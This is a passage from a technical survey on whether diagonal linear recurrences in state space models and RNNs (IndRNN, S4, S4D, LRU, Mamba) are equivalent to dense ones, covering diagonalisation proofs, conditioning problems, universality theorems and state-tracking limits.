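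The proposition is about which maps a network can represent, and dense and diagonal networks may still learn different ones in training. Orvieto and colleagues replaced a dense linear recurrence with a complex diagonal one whose initial eigenvalues had nearly the same distribution. Accuracy rose from 72.2 to 86.5 per cent on images read pixel by pixel, and from 50.4 to 58.8 per cent on ListOps.

### Does an IndRNN contain the dense linear network?

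Li and colleagues used the same algebra in 2018 to argue that two IndRNN layers can do whatever one dense layer can. They removed the activation function and set the recurrent weights of the second layer to zero, which makes it an ordinary feedforward layer. In IndRNN notation, where $x_t$ is the input again, the first layer ($f$) and the second ($s$) compute

$$h_{f,t} = W_f x_t + \mathrm{diag}(u)\,h_{f,t-1}, \qquad h_{s,t} = W_s h_{f,t}.$$

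If $W_s$ is invertible, substituting $h_{f,t} = W_s^{-1}h_{s,t}$ gives

$$h_{s,t} = W_s W_f x_t + W_s\,\mathrm{diag}(u)\,W_s^{-1} h_{s,t-1}.$$

This is a dense recurrence with the recurrent matrix $U = W_s\,\mathrm{diag}(u)\,W_s^{-1}$, so the second layer acts as $Q$. The argument is correct so far, and it covers every $U$ with such a factorisation. To cover the rest, Li and colleagues reasoned that a small perturbation makes any matrix diagonalisable and that a stable network should tolerate small perturbations. They concluded that every dense linear network is a special case of a two-layer IndRNN. Their 2019 paper repeats this conclusion.

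The perturbation step fails. It is valid over the complex numbers, but the weights of an IndRNN are real, and $W_s\,\mathrm{diag}(u)\,W_s^{-1}$ then has only real eigenvalues. Consider a rotation by a quarter turn,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$. A real matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ has real eigenvalues only if $(a-d)^2 + 4bc$ is at least zero. For $R$ this quantity is −4. If no entry changes by more than $\varepsilon$, it can rise to at most $4\varepsilon^2 - 4(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 8\varepsilon - 4$, which stays negative until $\varepsilon$ reaches one half. Some entry therefore has to change by at least 0.5, in a matrix whose largest entries are 1.

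*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) gives the general condition. Matrices that are diagonalisable over the real numbers can approximate a real matrix arbitrarily closely if and only if all its eigenvalues are real. The argument of Li and colleagues therefore holds for dense linear networks whose states only fade, grow or flip sign, and fails for any whose states rotate. An IndRNN layer with $N$ distinct recurrent weights can still match any filter over its first $N$ steps, but it needs one unit per step, whereas a dense network needs only two units to produce a damped wave.

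A theorem by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, addresses the same question for real matrices of any even size $d$ and rank at least two. It compares the matrices that a real change of basis can make diagonal with those that it can make block-diagonal, with blocks of two units. Only the second set is dense, meaning that it contains matrices arbitrarily close to every matrix under consideration. The counterexample for the first set is a matrix whose eigenvalues include the pair $1 \pm i$. Eigenvalues change continuously with the entries of a matrix, so every matrix close enough to this one also has a complex eigenvalue, and no real change of basis can make it diagonal. Blocks of two are enough because a complex pair of eigenvalues corresponds to a rotation and scaling of two real numbers.

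Cai and colleagues also calculated how rare the real diagonal case is among random matrices. If the entries of a $d \times d$ matrix are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the probability that all its eigenvalues are real is $2^{-d(d-1)/4}$, which is about 71 per cent for two units and about one in six million for ten. Trained matrices are not random draws, so these figures don't predict what training produces. Cai and colleagues built their own network from small recurrent groups, with two units per group by default.

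### Keeping only the real part

In their introduction, Cai and colleagues extend the criticism to complex diagonal networks that discard imaginary parts to obtain a real output, and name Orvieto and colleagues' model. These networks, they write, also lose the features that capture periodic patterns, "as suggested by Theorem 1". The theorem is about real diagonal matrices, however, and does not bear on complex ones. A direct calculation contradicts the remark. Let $c = |c|e^{i\varphi}$ be the product of a unit's input and output weights, and $\lambda = |\lambda|e^{i\theta}$ its eigenvalue. Then

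$$\mathrm{Re}(c\lambda^k) = |c|\,|\lambda|^k \cos(k\theta + \varphi),$$

which is a damped wave with the full period of the complex unit.

The LRU takes the real part only at the output, after the recurrence, so the imaginary part of the state still reaches the next step. Discarding it inside the recurrence would cause the problem that Cai and colleagues describe. For the eigenvalue $0.9i$, the filter 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.66 would become 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, because the first multiplication makes a real state purely imaginary, and discarding the imaginary part then leaves zero.

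Taking the real part doesn't lose anything from a real dense network either. Its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, $\lambda$ and $\bar\lambda$, and the two contributions from each pair add up to twice the real part of one contribution. Gu and colleagues use this to store only half of the units in S4D. The two real numbers that make up a complex unit form the kind of block that Cai and colleagues proved sufficient, so their theorem supports the LRU and S4D.

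### Two modes that cancel

An exact equivalence may still be useless as an explanation. Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.91 \end{pmatrix},$$

feed the input into the second unit and read the output from the first. The second unit has a memory that fades by a factor of 0.91 per step and passes its state to the first unit, which fades by 0.9. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.91, so the matrix is diagonalisable, and the diagonal form gives the filter

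$$K_\ell = 100 \cdot 0.91^\ell - 100 \cdot 0.9^\ell.$$

The response peaks at 4.07 at a lag of 10 steps, where it is the sum of two modes, 38.94 and −34.87, contributed by the two independent units. Both modes are largest in magnitude at lag 0 and decay with a time constant of about 10 steps, while the response starts at zero and rises for 10 steps. Neither mode is therefore meaningful by itself, and deleting the second to find out what it does would make the response at lag 10 almost ten times as large.

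The response is easier to understand in the original coordinates, where the units are connected. An impulse stays in the second unit for some number of steps, crosses to the first and stays there for the rest. Over 10 steps there are ten such routes, whose contributions are each between 0.39 and 0.43 and add up to 4.07. The description with independent units obscures this simple chain because it expresses the response using two large numbers.

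The trouble comes from the eigenvectors, which point in almost the same direction. The weights of the modes are 1 divided by the gap between the eigenvalues, so a gap of 0.001 would make them 1,000. If both diagonal entries are 0.9, there is no diagonal form, although the response at lag 10 only drops to 3.87. The eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes, and replacing the zero in the lower left corner with −0.001 turns them into a complex pair with a period of about 182 steps. The response at lag 10 is then 4.01, less than 2 per cent lower than in the original network. An analyst who relied on the eigenvalues would report an oscillation in one network and two plain decays in the other, although the two respond in nearly the same way over this range.

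The standard measure of this danger is the condition number $\kappa(Q) = \|Q\|\,\|Q^{-1}\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. It equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and of equal length. In the example it is about 200, even after scaling the eigenvectors to length 1. In analysing memory, Rochau shows that the norm of $A^\ell$ is at most $\kappa(Q)$ times the largest $|\lambda|^\ell$. An analyst can therefore use the eigenvalues to judge how fast a dense network forgets when $\kappa(Q)$ is near 1, but when it is large, the state can grow for a long time before it decays.

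### S4's original matrix and what S4D drops

S4 had an extreme version of this problem. Its initial matrix comes from HiPPO, a theory of how to summarise a signal's past as the signal arrives. With this matrix, each state holds one coefficient of an approximation of the input history by Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves with more and more bends. The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, $-1, -2, \dots, -N$.

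For the eigenvectors, however, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* derives the exact diagonalising matrix and finds entries that grow roughly as $2^{4N/3}$, where $N$ is the number of states. With 64 states, the largest entry exceeds $10^{24}$, so the modes would have to cancel far more precisely than ordinary double-precision arithmetic allows with its roughly 16 digits. Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*, remark that in such cases "the true spectral information becomes meaningless".

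S4 avoids the problem by splitting the matrix in two:

$$A = A^{(N)} - PP^\top.$$

The first part has perpendicular eigenvectors, so a change of basis with condition number 1 makes it diagonal. The second has rank one, so at every moment it forms one weighted sum of all the states and feeds it back to each state, scaled by that state's own weight. After the change of basis, this sum is the only connection between the units of S4.

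S4D drops the second term instead of absorbing it into the surrounding weights, as was done with $Q$ above, so it is a different system from S4 rather than S4 in new coordinates. Gu and colleagues proved that if the input weights are also halved, the filters of S4D's individual states approach those of S4 as the number of states grows. They note that this depends on the special structure of the HiPPO matrix and is false for such sums in general.

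Yu and colleagues found that the agreement is weaker than this suggests. For any one sufficiently smooth input, the difference between the two outputs shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but it doesn't shrink uniformly over all inputs. The diagonal system responds with sharp spikes at certain frequencies, and adding states moves the last spike to a higher frequency without making it smaller. An input disturbance at one of these frequencies can therefore affect S4D much more than S4. They also point out that the states lose their interpretation. Each state of S4 interacts with the others, but is initially a known coefficient of the input's history. In S4D the states are independent, and we know their decay rates and frequencies instead.

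Their alternative is to add a small perturbation to the HiPPO matrix and diagonalise the result. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors are far from the true ones, but multiplied together they closely reproduce the original matrix. The approximation is accurate enough for computing with the model, and the version with several inputs and outputs averaged 87.6 per cent on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences. But the approximation is a poor basis for interpretation, because the time constants depend on the perturbation.

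An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that giving a diagonal network the same eigenvalues as a dense one is not enough to make it behave the same way. The real-valued S4D had the eigenvalues $-1, \dots, -N$, exactly those of S4's original matrix, but it was less accurate than the complex S4D. The real-valued S4D is algebraically equivalent to S4 with its original matrix, but it would need extremely large and precisely matched weights to behave like it.

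### What the diagonal form settles

Diagonal form gives an analyst a preferred set of units, which a dense linear layer lacks. Any invertible matrix $V$ turns a dense layer with recurrent matrix $A$ into another with recurrent matrix $V^{-1}AV$, different states and the same outputs. The layer's behaviour therefore doesn't single out one set of units as the right one, and the role of unit 17 may differ from one version to another.

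Requiring the recurrent matrix to be diagonal removes most of this freedom. Suppose the eigenvalues are distinct and every mode receives some input and affects some output. If $V^{-1}\Lambda V$ is also diagonal, it has the same eigenvalues, possibly in another order. Once we undo any reordering, $V$ must satisfy $\Lambda V = V\Lambda$, or entry by entry $(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)V_{ij} = 0$. The off-diagonal entries of $V$ are therefore zero, so $V$ can only rescale each unit, and the coordinates are fixed up to order and scale. If the layer keeps only the real part of its output, we can also replace a complex unit by its conjugate.

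The order of the units is arbitrary, and so is the scale of each unit's state. The scale matters more because the output weights can compensate for it, so the relative size of two units' activations does not indicate their relative importance. The phase of a complex unit's state is also arbitrary. An analyst should compare units by their eigenvalues and by the products of their input and output weights, which do not depend on these choices.

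If two units share an eigenvalue, the conclusion fails, because any invertible mixture of the two gives an equally valid pair. When eigenvalues are merely close, the coordinates are mathematically unique, but the layer's behaviour hardly constrains them, as the example with 0.9 and 0.91 shows. Diagonal designs, including the LRU, don't rule out equal or close eigenvalues.

### One basis for many matrices

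When the transition depends on the input, the recurrent matrix changes from step to step, so a single $Q$ has to diagonalise every matrix that can occur. Applying a classical theorem of linear algebra to recurrences, Rochau shows that such a $Q$ exists if and only if each matrix is diagonalisable and all of them commute with one another. They must commute because diagonal matrices do, and a change of basis preserves commutation.

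The equivalence fails for a network that can apply either of two operations to a pair of units: swapping their states, or flipping the sign of the second. Each operation is diagonalisable, but no single basis makes both diagonal because they don't commute. Applied in one order they rotate the state a quarter turn clockwise, and in the other order a quarter turn anticlockwise. A small perturbation can make a matrix with too few eigenvectors diagonalisable, but it can't solve this problem, because two matrices that don't commute still don't commute after any small enough change.

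By this criterion, S4D, the LRU and the Mamba models (language models with input-dependent transitions) all have a diagonal form. DeltaNet and RWKV-7, recurrent designs whose transitions mix the state in input-dependent directions, generally do not.

Rochau also shows what happens if the basis itself may change at every step. Suppose that all transitions are invertible, and let $\Pi_t = A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_0$ be the product of the transitions so far. In the coordinates $\tilde h_t = \Pi_t^{-1}h_t$, the recurrence becomes

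$$\tilde h_t = \tilde h_{t-1} + \Pi_t^{-1} b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the weighted input. Every unit now simply adds up what it receives, which is as independent as a unit can be. The price is that the input and output maps contain $\Pi_t$, and so may depend on the entire sequence up to that point. All the interaction over time has moved out of the recurrence into maps that no longer treat each step separately. Independence of the units is therefore informative only together with a limit on what the maps around them may do. A fixed $Q$ respects that limit, because the new maps look at no more of the input than the old ones did.

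### Why an activation function blocks the argument

None of this carries over exactly to a nonlinear recurrence. Put $h_t = Qz_t$ into the dense update $h_t = \sigma(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$, with $U = Q\Lambda Q^{-1}$:

$$z_t = Q^{-1}\sigma\big(Q(\Lambda z_{t-1} + Q^{-1}Wx_t)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ now acts between $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$, in the old coordinates, so the two matrices cancel only for very special $Q$, such as a reordering of the units or, with ReLU, a positive rescaling of each unit.

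In the first example, if the sum coordinate is 0 and the difference coordinate is 2 just before the activation function, the two old values are 1 and −1. ReLU changes these to 1 and 0, which makes the sum and the difference both 1. The sum is no longer zero because the difference was nonzero, so the activation function has reintroduced the interaction that diagonalisation removed from the matrix.

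Cai and colleagues motivate their design by moving $Q$ outside $\sigma$, and acknowledge that this step is only approximate unless the activation is linear. Li and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the relation between an IndRNN and a nonlinear dense network was "yet to be established theoretically", and offered their experimental results instead.

Treating a ReLU network as linear between switches doesn't restore the equivalence. While a given set of units is active, the update is linear with matrix $S_tU$, where $S_t$ is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Each pattern of activity gives a different matrix, and these matrices generally do not commute. For the two units above, with their weights of 0.7 and 0.2, the matrix with both units active does not commute with the matrix with only the first active. By Rochau's criterion, no fixed basis makes both diagonal,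 so an analyst who diagonalises the dense network for one pattern of activity has to diagonalise it again when a unit switches.

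## Approximation proofs: memory in the recurrence, computation in the mixing layers

A fixed change of basis generally cannot make the units of a nonlinear dense network independent. A diagonal linear recurrence can still approximate what such a network computes if a feedforward network processes its state. Orvieto, De and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* for any sufficiently regular causal map on sequences of limited length. In their proof, the recurrence only stores the inputs, and the feedforward network does all the nonlinear computation.

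*Kernel Modelling of Fading Memory Systems* (2024) traces this design to Boyd and Chua, who in 1985 approximated nonlinear systems with a bank of linear filters followed by a polynomial in the filters' current states. The newer theorem also gives sizes for both parts and covers diagonal recurrences with complex units.

### The theorem and its width conditions

A causal map turns inputs $v_1, \dots, v_L$, each a list of $M$ numbers, into outputs $y_1, \dots, y_L$, where $y_k = T_k(v_1, \dots, v_k)$ depends only on the inputs up to step $k$. The function $T_k$ may differ from step to step. The approximating network consists of a linear embedding of each input, one diagonal recurrence with $N$ units, and a feedforward network with one hidden layer of $D$ neurons. The feedforward network has the same weights at every step and receives only the current state of the recurrence.

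Suppose that the inputs are bounded and that $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error. According to the theorem, some choice of weights keeps the error below $\varepsilon$ for every input sequence if

$$N \ge \dim(\mathcal V), \qquad D \ge O(L/\varepsilon^2).$$

Here $\dim(\mathcal V)$ is the dimension of the space that contains the input sequences. If the sequences are unrestricted, this dimension is $LM$, so a single-channel input with 1,000 steps requires 1,000 units.

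### Storing the inputs

Take one input channel $u$ and set all input weights to 1. After $k$ steps, unit $n$ holds

$$x_{n,k} = \lambda_n^{k-1}u_1 + \lambda_n^{k-2}u_2 + \dots + \lambda_n u_{k-1} + u_k.$$

Each unit gives one linear equation for the $k$ unknown inputs. The coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix $V_k$, in which each row lists the powers of one eigenvalue. With $k$ units, its determinant is, up to sign, the product of the differences $\lambda_i - \lambda_j$ over all pairs $i < j$. The state therefore determines the inputs if the eigenvalues are distinct, and $L$ units are enough for every step of the sequence.

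Two units with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 show how this works. After the inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, their states are

$$a = 0.9u_1 + u_2, \qquad b = 0.5u_1 + u_2.$$

The difference $a - b$ is $0.4u_1$, so multiplying it by 2.5 recovers $u_1$. The other input is $u_2 = -1.25a + 2.25b$. Neither input can be recovered from one unit alone. A third input would give two equations in three unknowns, so the two units would no longer determine all the inputs.

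With $M$ channels, the construction gives each channel its own $L$ units. Compressible inputs need fewer units. If every input sequence is a weighted sum of $P$ fixed patterns, the state only has to determine the $P$ weights, so $P$ units can be enough however long the sequence is.

The decoding formula changes as the sequence grows, so a feedforward network with fixed weights needs the step number as an input. The construction adds a unit with eigenvalue 1 that receives a constant input of 1 and therefore counts the steps. The LRU's parameterization excludes an eigenvalue of exactly 1, but 0.999 would also work in principle. The unit's state after $k$ steps would then be $1000(1 - 0.999^k)$, which rises at every step and so identifies $k$.

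### Decoding and computing

The width of the feedforward network depends on how quickly its target function varies. The proof measures this with the Barron constant,

$$C_f = \int \|\omega\|\,|F(\omega)|\,d\omega,$$

where $F$ is the Fourier transform of $f$. The constant adds up the waves that make up $f$ and weights each by its frequency. A theorem that Barron proved in 1993 guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for inputs of size up to $r$ if the hidden layer has at least $2r^2C_f^2/\varepsilon^2$ neurons.

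At step $k$, the feedforward network has to recover the stored inputs with a reconstruction matrix $\Omega_k$ and then apply $T_k$. It can approximate the combined function $f_k(x) = T_k(\Omega_k x)$ directly. The Barron constant of $f_k$ is at most $\|\Omega_k\|$ times that of $T_k$, where $\|\Omega_k\|$ is the matrix's largest stretching factor, so the sufficient width grows by a factor of $\|\Omega_k\|^2$. Orvieto and colleagues call this a penalty for reconstruction.

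One set of weights also has to serve all $L$ steps. The proof joins the functions $f_1, \dots, f_L$ into one by treating the step count $t$ as another input:

$$\tilde f(x,t) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} f_k(x)\,h(t-k).$$

The function $h$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero and vanishes at a distance of 1 or more, so only $f_k$ remains at step $k$. The Barron constant of the sum is of order $L$, but Barron's bound squares the constant, so this argument gives a width of order $L^2/\varepsilon^2$ rather than the $L/\varepsilon^2$ in the theorem. Both expressions also leave out the Barron constant of $T_k$, which can account for much of a task's difficulty. If the correct output changes sharply with small changes in the inputs, this constant is large and the feedforward network has to be wide.

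The theorem fixes $L$ in advance and does not cover longer sequences. Proofs without that limit usually assume fading memory, which means that two histories with nearly the same recent past produce nearly the same output. Under this assumption, *Universal discrete-time reservoir computers with stochastic inputs and linear readouts* (2017) proves that linear recurrences followed by polynomials are universal.

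Wu and Sepulchre (2026), in *A Scale-Space Theory of Memory*, showed that real units are enough for a narrower class of memories: those that work the same way at every time scale and whose response after the input stops never changes sign more often than the past input did. This excludes memories that oscillate on their own. A finite number of real units, followed by a fixed nonlinear function of their states, can approximate any memory in this class that also fades. The proof gives no estimate of the network size required. It needs only that any two different input histories leave at least one possible unit in different states, so the recurrence again serves to store the input.

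### Nearby eigenvalues and the case for complex ones

Distinct eigenvalues guarantee reconstruction in exact arithmetic, but when the eigenvalues are close, small errors in the states can make the reconstruction useless in practice. If the two units above have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.89, their states differ by only $0.01u_1$, and the decoder has to multiply this difference by 100. An error of 0.01 in one state then changes the recovered input by 1. The penalty $\|\Omega\|^2$ rises from about 19 to about 36,000, and the condition number of the Vandermonde matrix rises from 7.5 to 360.

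Stable real eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1, so they crowd together as units are added. With ten units whose eigenvalues are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, recovering the first of ten inputs from the units' states requires weights as large as about 347,000. For real eigenvalues in general, the condition number grows exponentially with the number of units.

Complex eigenvalues can be spread over a whole disc. After two steps, a single unit with eigenvalue $i$ holds $u_2 + iu_1$, so its real part is $u_2$ and its imaginary part is $u_1$, with no amplification. Ten units can have as their eigenvalues the ten complex numbers whose tenth power is 1, which are evenly spaced around the unit circle. The states are then the discrete Fourier transform of the inputs, so the condition number is exactly 1 and each decoding weight has a magnitude of 0.1.

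The magnitude of the eigenvalues matters as well as their spacing. At a magnitude of 0.9, an input from 100 steps ago retains less than 0.003 per cent of its weight, leaving almost nothing to decode. This supports the common practice of initialising complex eigenvalues just inside the unit circle.

The evenly spaced store can also be written as a ring of ten connected units, in which each unit passes its whole state to the next and one unit receives the input. After ten steps each unit holds exactly one input, so it is easy to tell what each one stores. The ring's eigenvalues are the same ten numbers, and diagonalising it produces the store with independent units, once the next layer has absorbed the change of basis. In this diagonal version, every unit holds a mixture of all ten inputs.

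Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models*, proved a similar gap for filters. Their result applies to a complex unit whose filter loses at most half its strength over $t$ steps, whose eigenvalue lies at least about 12 degrees from the real axis, and whose input and output weights have a product of magnitude at least 1. A real diagonal layer needs at least $\lfloor t/9\rfloor - 1 - 4\varepsilon$ units to match that filter with a total error of $\varepsilon$. For 900 steps and a total error of 1, it needs at least 95 units to match the one complex unit. It needs this many because its filter is a sum of decaying real exponentials, which can change sign only a limited number of times, and that limit grows with the number of units.

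To copy an input after a delay of $t$ steps, a real layer needs either the number of units or the size of the weights to grow exponentially with $t$, whereas linear growth is enough for a complex layer. These proofs assume fixed eigenvalues. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments with input-dependent transitions, on some tasks real units did as well as complex ones or better.

### Tests of reconstruction

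Orvieto and colleagues tested how well the recurrence stores its input, using images of handwritten digits read as sequences of 784 pixels. They reconstructed the images from the final state with the inverse of the Vandermonde matrix. When they drew eigenvalues at random from the whole unit disc, they could recover only the most recent pixels. When they drew eigenvalues with magnitudes close to 1, 784 units gave an almost perfect image and 512 a satisfactory one. Eigenvalues spaced evenly on the unit circle gave perfect images with 784 units but visible artefacts with fewer.

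Compressible inputs needed far fewer units. For sequences of 4,096 steps built from 32 wavelets (short, localised waves), 64 units were enough when all magnitudes were at least 0.99, and about 256 when they were at least 0.95. Algebraically, 32 units would be enough, but poor conditioning makes more necessary.

Training the recurrence together with its decoder also helped. With 256 units, an LRU layer and a linear decoder reconstructed both the digits and 1,024-pixel Pathfinder images almost perfectly. In small layers, a nonlinear decoder was more accurate. These networks were trained to reconstruct their inputs, so the results show how much a diagonal recurrence can store, but not what it stores after training on another task.

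### Tests on dynamical systems

A second set of experiments tested the whole theorem. Models consisting of one diagonal recurrence and one feedforward network had to imitate systems of differential equations driven by a varying input.

The first system was a model of protein signalling with five variables, whose equations included feedback and products of variables. A network with 128 units and 256 hidden neurons learned it from 10,000 examples of 2,048 steps each. Its error on new inputs was about 0.0017, nearly the same as on the training data. The inputs were mixtures of 16 slow wavelets, which explains why 128 units were enough for 2,048 steps.

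A linear readout of the state already worked quite well on the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey. A linear filter could therefore do most of the task, so success on it is weak evidence for the theorem. Training the eigenvalues helped a great deal and moved them slightly inward from the unit circle, which shortened the units' memories.

The chaotic Lorenz system was a harder test. No linear readout learned anything useful. With 256 units and 1,024 hidden neurons, the network captured most of the behaviour over 512 steps, though it was less accurate at the edge of the interval. It also performed very well when the recurrence kept its random initial eigenvalues and only the parts around it were trained. This setup is the closest to the proof, in which the memory is generic and the feedforward network performs the task-specific computation.

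Results for all these networks varied greatly between random seeds. Orvieto and colleagues ran six seeds and reported the one with the best test performance. Reporting the best seed is a fair way to show that good weights exist, which is the theorem's only claim, but it does not show that training finds them reliably.

### The LRU ablation of 2023

The theorem came after an experiment in the 2023 paper that introduced the LRU. Orvieto and colleagues trained the same six-layer network with three kinds of dense recurrence, using three seeds for each. The networks with no activation function inside the recurrence had the highest average accuracy on all four tasks that any of the three kinds could learn, which was surprising because many researchers had considered that function essential.

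| Activation in the recurrence | Images, pixel by pixel | ListOps | Text classification | Document matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 69.7 | 37.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| tanh | 69.9 | 43.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| none (linear) | 72.2 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

The gap on ListOps looks large, but the ReLU figure has a standard error of 8 points, so the comparison with tanh is more reliable. On document matching, the difference between linear and tanh is within the noise. None of the three scored above chance on Pathfinder or its longer version.

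The linear recurrence in this table is dense. Making it diagonal produced the large gains on images and ListOps described earlier, but it lowered accuracy from 89.1 to 87.4 per cent on text and from 89.1 to 87.8 per cent on document matching. The finished LRU recovered these losses.

A linear recurrence may reach higher accuracy because it is easier to train rather than because it can represent more. In a small experiment in the same paper, single-layer networks were trained to learn a fixed 100-step filter, and the linear ones converged faster than the tanh ones at every learning rate tried. The target was linear, which favours the linear networks, but the result is consistent with an advantage in training.

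### How the mixing layers make up for a linear recurrence

Orvieto and colleagues gave two explanations for how nonlinearities between layers can replace those inside the recurrence. One is that they create new frequencies. A linear layer that receives a sine wave can only return a sine wave of the same frequency, rescaled and shifted. ReLU cuts off the lower half of the wave. The result is the sum of the original wave at half strength, a constant of about 0.32 times the original amplitude, and new waves at even multiples of the original frequency. The next recurrent layer can filter each of these separately.

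The paper emphasises the transfer to higher frequencies, but the constant part is just as useful. A slow unit in the next layer can average it to measure the oscillation's recent strength regardless of phase, which no linear filter of the original signal can do.

Their other explanation draws on Koopman operator theory, which describes a nonlinear system through a larger set of measurements that evolve linearly. Consider

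$$a_{k+1} = 0.9a_k, \qquad b_{k+1} = 0.5b_k + a_k^2.$$

Adding the measurement $c = a^2$ makes the system linear, because $c_{k+1} = 0.81c_k$ and $b_{k+1} = 0.5b_k + c_k$. The three eigenvalues are distinct, so three independent units can represent the whole system once a feedforward layer has computed the square. Most nonlinear systems need infinitely many measurements to become linear this way.

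The measurements in this example no longer evolve linearly once the system has an input. If $a_{k+1} = 0.9a_k + u_k$, then $c_{k+1}$ contains the product $1.8a_ku_k$. The extension of Koopman theory that the paper cites solves this by letting every measurement depend on the entire input sequence, including future inputs. A mixing layer receives one step at a time, so it cannot compute such measurements. The argument is therefore a heuristic, and Orvieto and colleagues acknowledge that a quantitative version would take substantial technical work.

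A stack of layers can still handle this example directly. A unit with eigenvalue 0.9 in the first layer computes $a$, the mixing layer squares it, and a unit with eigenvalue 0.5 in the second layer computes $b$. Wu and Sepulchre give an example of the same form, with a cube between two linear units.

This works because $a$ influences $b$ but $b$ does not influence $a$. If each variable affects the other, no such order of layers exists. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) proved that nonlinearities between layers cannot in general replace products of input and state inside the recurrence. Their result is compatible with the universality theorem because that theorem allows the network to grow with the length of the sequence.

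### Does the entanglement only move?

In the theorem's construction, the difficulty of analysis moves entirely from the recurrence to the feedforward network. The eigenvalues only have to be distinct, so they can be random, and the task determines only the feedforward weights. An analyst could work out every time constant and period without learning anything about the task. A unit's role also can't be described without reference to the other units, since even in the two-unit example the first input appears only in the difference between the states. The feedforward network is no easier to interpret, because it decodes and computes in a single pass.

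Training may find a very different solution in the same architecture. Suppose the task is to report whether a signal contains a rhythm with a period of 12 steps. One solution stores the whole signal in the recurrent state and uses the feedforward network to detect the rhythm. Another uses a single complex unit tuned to that period, such as the earlier one with eigenvalue $0.95e^{i\pi/6}$, and the feedforward network only compares the magnitude of the unit's state with a threshold. In this second solution, the recurrence discards most of the signal and performs most of the computation, and the unit's eigenvalue shows which rhythm it detects.

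Trained networks also seem too small to store their whole input. On the benchmark task with about 16,000 steps, the LRU had 256 complex units per layer, or 512 real numbers for each reading direction. A linear recurrence of that size cannot store every pixel of an arbitrary image, but it could store a compressed version or whatever the task requires.

Hankel singular values, from control theory, give a finer measure. They rank the directions in a linear layer's state space by how strongly the input drives them and how strongly they affect the output. For a layer that adds up two units with input weights of 1, eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 give singular values of 5.98 and 0.62. Eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.89 give 10.07 and 0.006, so the layer in effect has only one direction despite having two units.

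Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, computed these values in LRU layers during training and removed the weak directions early on. The shrunken networks largely kept their accuracy and outperformed networks that were small from the start. Many directions were evidently unnecessary for the finished network, though they may have helped it learn.

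Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion about ordinary training. In their image classifiers, the Hankel singular values fell off slowly, and removing directions after training reduced accuracy. Adding a penalty on the sum of these values made the layers up to ten times more compressible while keeping them accurate. Ordinary training had therefore spread the signal over many more directions than the task required.

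The directions in both studies are combinations of units, so a few strong directions may involve many units. A direction with a high value could also carry either a record of past inputs that the feedforward network still has to decode or a feature that the recurrence has already extracted, and the value alone does not show which.

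## Impossibility proofs: what independent units cannot track, and what depth adds

The universality theorem lets the network grow with the length of the sequence. State tracking tests what a network of fixed size can do. Each input changes the state of some system, and the network has to report the current state after every step, however long the sequence is. For example, a program might set x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2 and then swap pairs of variables. Swapping x with y and then y with z leaves x at 1, but the same swaps in the opposite order leave it at 2.

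The theory describes such tasks with groups. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives an operation in the set, one operation does nothing, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. If the order of the operations never matters, the group is Abelian. Addition modulo $n$ forms the Abelian group $C_n$, and tracking $C_2$ means reporting parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. The group $S_n$ of all permutations of $n$ objects is not Abelian for $n \ge 3$, as the swaps show.

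### Multipliers that depend on the input

The main results cover networks with input-dependent transitions. This class is stronger than S4D and the LRU, whose multipliers are fixed after training, so the limits on what it can track also apply to them.

Units with fixed multipliers cannot even track parity, as Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024. A unit with the multiplier −1 flips the sign of its state at every step, whether the input is zero or one. A unit with the multiplier 1 can count the ones, but the count grows without limit, and a computer eventually cannot tell neighbouring counts apart. If the multiplier can depend on the input, one unit can track parity by multiplying its state by −1 when it reads a one and by 1 when it reads a zero. To add modulo $n$, it multiplies by $e^{2\pi i m/n}$ when it reads the number $m$, so its state moves among $n$ points on a circle. The standard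 Mamba model has input-dependent multipliers, but they are all positive, so it cannot track parity.

### One layer tracks only Abelian groups

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single diagonal layer can track a group at finite precision if and only if the group is Abelian. The multipliers may be complex numbers that depend on the input in any way, and the readout may be any function of the state. Finite precision means that very small differences vanish and all values beyond some threshold count as infinite.

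Each unit updates its state by $h \mapsto \lambda(u)h + b(u)$. Without the input term $b(u)$, the result would be immediate, because numbers have the same product in any order. But steps that include this term need not commute, since doubling a number and then adding 1 gives a different result from adding 1 and then doubling. Most of the proof goes into showing that the added term does not help.

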